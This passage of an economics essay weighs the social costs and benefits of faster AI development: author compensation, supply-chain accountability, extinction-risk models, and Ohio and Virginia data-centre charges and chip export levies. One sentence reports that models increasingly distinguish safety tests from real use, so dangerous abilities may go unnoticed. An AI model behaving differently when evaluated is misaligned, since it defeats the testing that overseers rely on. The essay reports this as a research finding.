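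Suppose a historian could write a book that would take $20,000 worth of her time. Readers would pay $18,000 for it, and developers would gain $5,000 by training on it. The book is worth writing because its benefits total $23,000, but if developers don't have to pay, she would lose $2,000, so she won't write it. The developers' gain is an unpaid external benefit, as with Pigou's lighthouse, and developers can cause this problem even when a court rules that their training was legal.

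The size of this effect depends on how much one more book adds to a model's value. Alsup noted that developers need hundreds of thousands of books, so using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other. As with Ana and Ben's data, similar works can be valuable together even when each adds almost nothing to the rest. If the historian's book adds only $50 to a model's value, licence fees would not change her decision. A specialist archive covering something no other text does might be worth far more.

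Sales that authors lose to machine-written books are mainly a price effect, like the illustrator's lost commissions. Under Chhabria's view, developers could still have to pay for these losses, because copyright law is meant to reward authors and doesn't have to follow the economist's distinction.

### Engineers who see harm as someone else's job

OpenAI responded to criticism over its Kenyan labellers partly by saying that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor, which managed their pay and mental health. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) compares this with Nike's early response to reports of children sewing its shoes.

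For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents, usually for about an hour. Most accepted that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone at another point in the chain should deal with it.

People who made general tools thought their work was too far from any particular use for them to be responsible for it. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines whose customer uses them to make gun barrels. Another, who built machine-translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the components, because others had written them, and expected the client who deployed the system to deal with biased translations. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence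 industry was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

The people closest to the user saw the possible harm most clearly, but some of it came from parts they had not built. A fault may therefore be found only by people who can't fix it, because those who could don't look for it. Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also makes it normal not to ask about the rest of the system.

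The 27 interviewees, only one of them a woman, are not a representative sample. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruiting services and introductions from other participants. People who agree to discuss responsible AI for an hour may care about it more than their colleagues do, so the attitude could be more common than it was among the interviewees. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and engineers at today's largest developers may feel closer to their users.

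Later papers mostly adopt the finding without testing it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each firm can blame another, and *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains between organisations among the conditions that make AI unaccountable. Cen and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that modularity spreads responsibility thinly. Researchers could test the finding by describing the same harm to a large sample of engineers, telling each one at random that they work on the dataset, the model or the finished product, and asking who should act.

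Widder and Nafus suggest that customers could routinely ask suppliers whether the people in a dataset consented to its use and what the labellers earned. Governments are large customers and could require an answer before they buy. The answer helps only if it gives the labellers' actual pay as well as the contract price. OpenAI's contract price of $12.50 an hour would have looked generous to anyone who did not ask how much of it reached the labellers.

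## Surveys and calculations of the social cost and benefit of faster AI

A supplier that brings every future AI model forward by a week also brings forward whatever good or harm those models do. This effect is separate from that of exhaust and unpaid hours, which do harm whether the next model arrives this year or in ten years.

### The value that innovators don't keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got most of the rest. A company that expects to keep $2 million of a $100 million gain will turn down a project that costs $5 million, although society would gain a net $95 million. Pigou's reasoning implies that the state should subsidise such projects.

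Customers' gains are not external in the usual sense, because customers are parties to the sale. But a developer deciding how fast to build its next model ignores any customer gain it can't charge for, just as it would ignore an external benefit.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated users' gains from AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The answers imply that the average user would want $124.50 a month, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026.

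Most users would have accepted far less than the average. Half would have given up the tools for about $11, while 12% refused even $500, and their answers account for nearly half of the average. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake.

The survey compares having AI with having none, but a supplier can usually only speed up or delay AI a little. Users' yearly gain rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. If better models caused the whole rise, delaying all of them by a month would have cost American users about $5.6 billion over a year. Losses to businesses would add to this. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects, from limited early data, that AI will make American output 1.5% higher by 2035. That is about $1,300 a year per person at recent levels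 of output.

### Deaths while waiting

Faster medical progress could be worth much more than better chatbots. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

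Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 400 with it, if all goes well. Launching it raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years gives an expected 40 years. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The 90% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't apply to a short delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence could prevent all these deaths but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should then accept a year's delay if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. For a month's delay, the threshold is about 0.05 points.

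The threshold is lower if AI speeds up medicine less than other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably bring a century's worth of new technology in less than a decade, with slower gains in fields that depend on lengthy experiments, such as drug development. Giving weight to future generations lowers the threshold further, because a catastrophe, unlike a delay, would prevent them from existing.

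### Less time to adapt

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with such rapid change. For example, suppose an AI model finds a flaw in hospital software, and three months later criminals get a model that can find it too. If hospitals take six months to install a repair, they are exposed for three months. If progress were half as fast, the criminals would need six months to catch up, and the hospitals would have installed the repair by then.

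Safety tests may also fall behind. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. More time would help only if someone used it to develop better tests.

Job losses can also do more harm when they come quickly. Suppose AI replaces 12,000 workers in a region where 200 suitable jobs open up each month. If the losses are spread over five years, there is a vacancy for each worker. If they all happen in one year, the average worker waits two years for a new job. The employers save the same wages in the end, but the workers lose income and skills, and the state may have to support them.

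Automation may also have a spillover through consumer spending. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a firm that replaces workers with AI ignores the sales other firms lose when those workers spend less. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation to correct this. The case for the tax is weaker if customers who pay lower prices, or shareholders who earn higher profits, spend their gains.

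### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and gains 10%. Each year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

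How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which Jones measures with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much they consume.

In a second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible rewards, along with the results of the simple model.

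| | γ = 1* | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model: years of running AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Simple model: total risk accepted | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Largest single risk worth taking for 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, for unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, for 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

*The last three rows use 1.01.

With γ at 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should not run AI at all. With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because the utility from consumption has an upper limit. A longer life justifies a much larger risk because its benefit isn't subject to that limit.

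Neither model lets society delay AI while researchers make it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's work, adds that option and allows for economic growth without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

Jones told Stanford GSB that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. If so, they could choose a pace of AI development that fits their own values but is too fast for everyone else.

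### What a 1% risk of death is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the usual American value of avoiding one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

This is a one-off sum for protecting the rest of a person's life. Jones suggests that if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, the sum could justify spending 5–10% of income each year, adjusted for how well the spending works. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for a decade.

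That answer depends heavily on guesses about how well safety spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. For example, spending nothing would be best if money reduced the risk only a fifth as well as in the main case.

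Scaling the $10 million up to large risks is also a problem, because it comes from what people would pay to avoid small ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk can't necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a 1-in-10 risk. Jones's full model allows for this by making each further sacrifice of consumption more painful. A rough version that leaves this out gives 40% of output instead of 15.8%.

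None of these results includes any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Both arguments support safety research more directly than a slowdown, because slowing AI reduces the risk only if people use the extra time well.

### A case for slower adoption

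Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may prove harmful. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, after 20 years on average if it does. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back.

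Waiting provides information, since each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a delay gives up only a small share of them. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

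Part of the long delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old. In the 40-year case, the formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years, when there is little to gain. Society would lose more by waiting to adopt an AI system that is already much better than what it replaces.

The model also assumes that people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology. If hospitals discover AI's dangers only by trying it, a few should start early. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and caution that nobody knows the right values for their model.

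In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a disaster would cost society three times a sector's output and cost the firm 1.7 times its output. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula then gives a starting tax of about 45% of output in the 40-year case and over 300% in the 60-year case, which amounts to a ban. The right tax also differs by sector, but a tax on chips can't be higher for a dangerous use than for a harmless one unless the seller knows how the buyer will use them.

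### What people think about risk and pace

Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% in that example by doubling the median answer in a 2022 survey of AI experts, about 10%, to include disasters short of extinction. Any weakness in the survey therefore also affects the 40-year and 60-year results.

Jones cites a larger survey from 2023, in which Katja Grace and others questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the researchers gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

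A more recent survey found that experts were more optimistic about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of 1,013 AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 adults. Among the adults, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

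The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about the pace of AI development. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Answers might depend on whether the questions mention medical benefits or foreign competitors.

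People seem less worried about their own jobs. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, only 20% of AI users thought AI was very or somewhat likely to automate their job. They may be right, but AI users may also be better placed than people who don't use AI.

Public evidence about how laboratory staff see extinction risk is mostly individual statements. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates the risk at more than 10%. Staff know more than outsiders about unreleased models. They also chose to work at a developer, and many own shares in one, so their views may differ from those of equally informed people who chose not to work at one.

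A stated probability of 10% is a judgment that can't be checked against a record of earlier superintelligences, whereas an insurer can check an estimate of house fires against past fires. It shows that an informed person takes the danger seriously, which is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but it leaves open how the danger depends on the speed of AI development. Someone could put the risk at 10% both at today's pace and at half that pace, because they expect the same flaws to go unfixed.

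### From a total risk to a tax on one chip

To set a Pigouvian tax on a chip's contribution to AI acceleration, a government would need to know how much sooner AI arrives because of the chip, how much an earlier arrival changes the risk, and how rivals respond.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) provides a formula for the arrival time. Let T₀ be the time until AI reaches some level of ability if a laboratory uses a share x₀ of its compute for research. If the laboratory changes that share to x, the new time, T, satisfies

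e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

Here ε is the elasticity of research output with respect to compute, and γ, which is unrelated to Jones's γ, is the rate at which growing compute speeds up research. Suppose compute triples each year, ε is 0.6 and the ability is two years away. Cutting research compute by 10% then delays the ability by only 26 days, or 3.5%, because a slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

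In the same example, 1% more research compute brings the ability forward by about 2.4 days. If developers used 10 million chips for research, 1% would be 100,000 chips, and each would bring it forward by about two seconds.

Two seconds could still matter a great deal. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so speeding up AI by a month would do $3.4 trillion of harm if it raised each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows the tax per chip under this assumption and two others. The last column covers the case where rivals would have put 95% of the chip's computing power to the same use if its buyer had not.

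| Effect of one month's acceleration on the risk of death | Tax per chip, no replacement | Tax per chip, 95% replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 points | $2.7 million | $140,000 |
| Rises by 0.001 points | $27,000 | $1,400 |
| Falls by 0.001 points, because medicine improves sooner | −$27,000 (a subsidy) | −$1,400 (a subsidy) |

All three rows are compatible with a 10% total risk of extinction. The $27,000 in the second row is slightly less than the roughly $30,000 markup on a $40,000 Nvidia chip, so by Buchanan's argument even that much harm would not justify a further tax.

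Faster AI development may also raise risk at some times and lower it at others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of very rapid AI progress in which safety researchers learn during a pause, but people remain exposed to existing AI systems. The paper measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−H). In this model, a one-month pause at the start lowers H by 0.117. If H would otherwise have been 0.5, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 61% to 68%.

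In the paper's assumed scenario, a pause helps less the later it starts, and after about 16 months it does harm, because the existing models are already dangerous and pausing prolongs exposure to them. Moving research compute into safety work during an early pause more than doubles the pause's benefit, to 0.255. These results show why a constant tax on speed could become wrong within a year. A later pause could instead help more if more capable models made safety research more productive, a point the paper credits to Bostrom.

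A tax per researcher would need the same information, along with each person's counterfactual contribution, which career records don't reveal.

### If one developer stops

Developers often respond to calls for restraint by saying that a rival would continue if they stopped. If a developer with a three-month lead closes down and its nearest rival keeps to its existing pace, the next advance comes three months late. That is a small effect for such a large sacrifice, and closing down could make things worse if the rival is less careful or hires the leader's staff.

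A chip maker, an investor or a researcher could make the same argument, and each may be right that their own effect is small. But if ten suppliers could each delay AI by a week, together they might delay it by ten weeks, or longer if buyers ran out of replacements. Someone who thinks a month's delay prevents even 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk should care about a week's delay.

Refusing publicly can also influence others. Suppose a researcher's resignation delays AI by one day and has a 5% chance of persuading 20 colleagues to leave, each of whom would add another day. That chance doubles the expected delay from one day to two. Charles Harding has publicly pledged not to seek a job at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, xAI or Meta for at least five years from January 2026. Harding admits that the pledge seems a bit silly when nobody else appears to be making it, but hopes it will help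 a little if others do the same. There is no evidence yet of how many people such pledges persuade.

Rivals could instead speed up when they see a chance to take the lead. Which response is more likely depends partly on whether they are racing because they want to or because they fear falling behind. Companies that fear falling behind might welcome a rule that slowed all of them equally, even if none would slow down alone.

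A national rule can't directly slow foreign developers. But if it slows American progress, a Chinese company that advances partly by distilling American models will have less to copy, while one that relies on its own research will keep its pace and catch up sooner.

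## What happened when power, chips and computing were charged for

Since 2025, governments have begun charging data centres and chip sellers without first settling how large the costs and benefits of faster AI development are. Ohio charges for the grid capacity that data centres reserve, Virginia charges for the electricity they use, and the federal government has demanded a share of the revenue from AI chips sold to China. Each charge is a natural experiment, because outsiders can compare behaviour before and after it. The comparisons are rough, because other things changed at the same time.

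### Ohio's charge for reserved capacity

Ohio's charge addresses the problem of the cancelled data centre, whose unused power lines other customers have to pay for. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) gives the revenue a regulated utility may collect in a year as

RR = O + δ + r × RB + T,

where O is operating cost, δ is depreciation, RB is the value of lines and plants not yet written off, r is the allowed return on that value, and T is tax. Suppose a utility builds $1 billion of lines for a data centre, writes them off evenly over 40 years and earns 7%. The lines add $25 million of depreciation and $70 million of return to the first year's bills. Utilities often divide the cost of shared lines according to how much power each group of customers draws at the busiest hours. If the data centre stands empty, other customers pay nearly all of the $95 million.

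AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped connecting new data centres in 2023. By the summer of 2025 it had requests from 50 customers for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). Asking for power cost a developer little, so a request was weak evidence that the developer would build. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio told AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium and charge data centres under a new tariff, or price schedule. The commission said the tariff was meant to protect other customers from the cost of underused lines (PUCO, 2025).

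The tariff applies to new data centres above 25 megawatts (MW). Their contracts run for up to 12 years, including up to four years to reach full use. The law firm Vorys explains that the minimum bill can reach 85% of contracted capacity, compared with 65% before. A developer that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 could pay for 85 instead of 65. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* adds that leaving early costs three years of payments, and that developers without strong credit must put up collateral worth half the minimum charges.

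The requests shrank at each step:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developers that paid for a formal study | 13,023 MW, at 36 sites |
| Contracts signed under the tariff by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

AEP Ohio considers this proof that the tariff filters out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies, in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), that the 30,000 MW figure was for the media and that the utility never used it for planning. The association's own *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) offers some support for this suspicion. It reports that the regulator's staff found AEP Ohio had counted some projected data-centre demand more than once, and that the utility accepted corrected numbers.

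These explanations are compatible. If most of the 30,000 MW was never going to be built, the tariff was still useful because it made developers reveal this, but it did not prevent 24,000 MW of data centres. The middle row of the table is better evidence of an effect on real plans, because those developers had paid for a study and withdrew more than half of the capacity once they saw the contract. Some may have left for other reasons, such as the connection date or a better site.

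The new terms also don't cover most of Ohio's contracted demand. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 MW, 68% of its current total, and its *Data Center Tariff* exempts existing customers for now. Some of those customers may have signed early to avoid the stricter rules.

### Did the projects go elsewhere?

While Ohio's queue shrank, contracted new demand across all the states served by the parent company, AEP, doubled to 56 gigawatts between autumn 2025 and February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). In Texas it rose from 13 to 36 gigawatts. This 23-gigawatt rise is close to the fall in Ohio, but it is poor evidence of leakage because nobody has shown that the same projects moved. Texas has its own rules for large customers, and Utility Dive reports that the Texas projects had signed letters of agreement under them.

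Developers can also stay in Ohio and generate their own power instead of using the grid. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), by the Buckeye Institute, a think tank that opposes the tariff, argues that the tariff pushes developers towards on-site gas power, which contributes nothing to shared lines. Five gas plants for Ohio data centres, totalling 1,000 MW, were already under development, according to Ohio House's *Will President Trump's ratepayer protection pledges tame rising electric bills*. But the Buckeye Institute also cites speed as a reason to build gas plants. A gas turbine can start within 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection can take four to five years. Developers in a hurry would probably want turbines even without the tariff.

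The tariff has gaps even when customers stay for the full contract. Twelve years of payments do not cover the cost of lines that last 40 years. In the example above, the utility would still have $700 million to write off when the contract ended, and it might not have another customer for the lines by then. The minimum bill also does not discourage electricity use. A developer that has to pay for 85 MW of grid capacity pays the same grid charges whether it uses 40 MW or 80 MW, so once it has signed, it has a reason to fill the building.

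The tariff also does not address PJM's capacity prices, although they have so far cost customers far more than idle lines have. PUCO (2026) dealt with part of this in August by requiring any data centre that wants to return to the utility's default electricity supply to give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the power bought for it. But everyone still pays the auction price that data centres help to raise.

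PJM caps its auction price, so a data centre that buys capacity there pays less than it costs to supply more. The 2027/28 auction ended 6,623 MW short of what PJM needed for reliability, after large customers, nearly all of them data centres, had added over 5,000 MW of demand. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) models a possible remedy in which data centres must build or contract for their own capacity, and so pay its true cost. The paper treats this requirement as a second-best correction that is useful because the auction price is capped. The requirement could also lead to more gas turbines near people's homes.

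### Other states copy the idea

Without waiting for results from Ohio, regulators approved 29 tariffs for very large customers in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, Utility Dive reports. By the end of March 2026, 51 were approved and 26 proposed, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Experts told Utility Dive it was too soon to judge the tariffs, partly because many states had not decided how to divide the costs of new infrastructure among customer groups.

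Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, will start a similar tariff in January 2027 with a 14-year contract. Dominion owns power plants as well as lines, so its minimum charge covers generation too. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the same 25 MW data centre would pay under five tariffs. At the rates it lists, one running at 89% of its peak would pay about 8.0 cents per kilowatt-hour under Dominion's new tariff and 6.5 cents under its old one.

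Whether other customers needed the protection is disputed. Watten and colleagues found no systematic shift of costs from businesses to households in data ending in 2024. A minimum bill still insures households at little cost, since a developer that builds what it promised loses little by accepting one. The manufacturers object instead to letting a utility single out one industry. Their appeal was pending in March, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

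### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres and has taxed their electricity since July 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until July 2028. According to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*, the tax also covers power that data centres generate themselves, which prevents the kind of avoidance that worries people in Ohio.

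The state aims to raise $600 million a year from the tax and will refund anything above that in proportion to what each operator paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 54.5 terawatt-hours of use would raise that amount. If data centres use more, the total after refunds stays at $600 million, which operators split among themselves, and another data centre would not increase it. At 70 terawatt-hours, for example, the average charge would fall to 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour.

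Even at the full rate, the tax can raise at most about a seventh of the $4.3 billion in annual damage that Muller estimated for Virginia. Electricity from a solar farm is also taxed at the same rate per kilowatt-hour as electricity from a gas plant, so the tax gives operators no incentive to choose cleaner power.

The state Senate had suggested a fee tied more closely to air pollution. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* describes a charge of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centres' diesel generators, depending on their capacity and emission standards. It would have raised $1.2 billion in its second year. But the fee would not have depended on how much a generator ran, and the difference of at most $10 per kilowatt between rates would have given data centres only a weak reason to buy cleaner models.

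Nobody has yet measured what the tax has done to electricity use. *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reported in October that the revenue was slow to arrive, but that is not evidence that operators cut back. A large effect is unlikely. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, described in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million. Even at full capacity, that data centre would pay Virginia at most $9.6 million a year in tax. A developer that could open a few weeks sooner in Virginia than elsewhere would willingly pay it.

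Governments can also come to depend on the money. *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* (Yancey, 2026) reports that the revenue helps lower premiums for 200,000 Virginians. This could give the state a financial interest in more data centres. The cap limits that incentive, because the state gains nothing from growth beyond $600 million.

### Tax breaks and private bargains

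Virginia taxes data centres' electricity use but subsidises them by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The new budget kept that exemption, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* puts the lost revenue at more than $1.5 billion a year, at least two and a half times what the new tax can bring in. Opponents of repealing the exemption feared that breaking a promise that runs to 2035 would damage Virginia's reputation among investors.

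Withdrawing such a break would affect developers much more than the electricity tax does. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state tax incentives costs a data centre about 60% as much as a year's delay, or roughly $300 million for a 100 MW site. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Most of it would presumably have gone to other states, so one state's repeal may affect the location of data centres more than their number. If every state repealed its exemption at once, developers could not get a better deal by moving to another state. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their incentives, but there is no measured effect yet.

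Communities can also bargain, as Coase would have expected where few parties are involved. *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers* (Kreps, 2026) advises officials to negotiate better terms before they reject a project. The largest bargain so far concerns the Ohio campus that Nvidia is backing for OpenAI. AEP (2026) announced that SB Energy would pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines. Only one developer needed the lines and only one utility could build them, so they had little trouble agreeing on who caused the cost.

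Ohio households, who are many and scattered, did less well. In August 2026 five data-centre companies agreed to support a fund that helps AEP Ohio's customers with their bills. *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the amount at $18 million, while *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) puts it at $8.4 million, enough for about 21,000 people. AEP says that $1 million helps about 2,600 people, or $385 each, so even the larger sum would reach fewer than 50,000 people, and the utility has about 1.5 million customers. A voluntary payment like this also doesn't rise when the companies use more power, so it doesn't discourage them from doing so.

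### Export controls on chips

The American controls on chip sales to China began in October 2022 as a ban on chips above a performance threshold. The Commerce Department required a licence for Nvidia's best AI chips and rarely granted one. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, which had slower connections to other chips and so fell just below the threshold. The department restricted the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

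The government then began allowing the banned sales in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. Rules issued in January 2026 required the chips to be tested in the United States and limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. The government would collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips passed through the country for testing, probably because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

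The levy applied to few sales at first. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter after the 15% deal, although its sales to China had been about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. The levy cannot explain a fall that large. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chips, partly to help domestic suppliers. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had licences to sell small quantities of the H200 but no revenue from them yet.

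Some chips reached China anyway. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth arrived in the three months after the April 2025 restriction. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which was legal for a long time. A ban makes each chip worth more inside the country, which rewards people who get around it.

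The effect of the controls on Chinese chip making is harder to isolate. They gave Huawei a protected market at home, but China was funding its chip industry long before 2022, and the controls also restrict the machines and memory that Huawei needs. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei is growing, but it has not replaced the supply that China lost to the controls.

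Chinese models stayed much closer to American ones than those production figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The controls may have failed, or the gap might have been even smaller without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, lent support to the second view when he said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first limit. Distillation, published research and rented machines also helped Chinese developers make up for the chips they lacked. Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls, so the size of their effect on the gap remains a guess.

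### Why a share of revenue is no Pigouvian tax

A Pigouvian tax depends on the harm that one more unit does, while a revenue share depends on the unit's price. If an H20 sells for $12,000 and an H200 for $30,000, the government would collect $1,800 on the H20 at 15% and $7,500 on the H200 at 25%. But the H200 has 6.7 times the computing power by the measure in the export rules, so the charge for each H20's worth of computing would fall to about $1,120. If the harm comes from giving a rival more compute, the government would be charging less per unit of harm on the more dangerous chip. If a shortage doubled the price of both chips, the charge would also double, with no change in the harm.

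The levy still changes incentives. It slightly reduces sales compared with free trade, but it allows more than the ban it replaced and gives the government a reason to approve more. In the earlier example of a monopolist whose chips cost $20 to make, a levy of 25% of revenue raises the price from $55 to about $58 and cuts sales from 35 chips to about 32, whereas the ban allowed none. The seller bears roughly three quarters of the charge.

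During a shortage, when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a Chinese buyer has to pay a third more than an American one for Nvidia to keep the same amount after the 25% share. The levy may therefore redirect chips to American developers without reducing the number made. That could widen the gap between the two countries but would do little to slow AI as a whole.

### Five charges compared

Most other proposals for taxing AI remain untested. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that discourage harm from taxes that redistribute gains or pay for oversight, and compare the things a government could tax.

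| Charge on | Who would pay | What it misses | Who would probably bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Users, through the developer | Training and models that firms run themselves | Mostly users |
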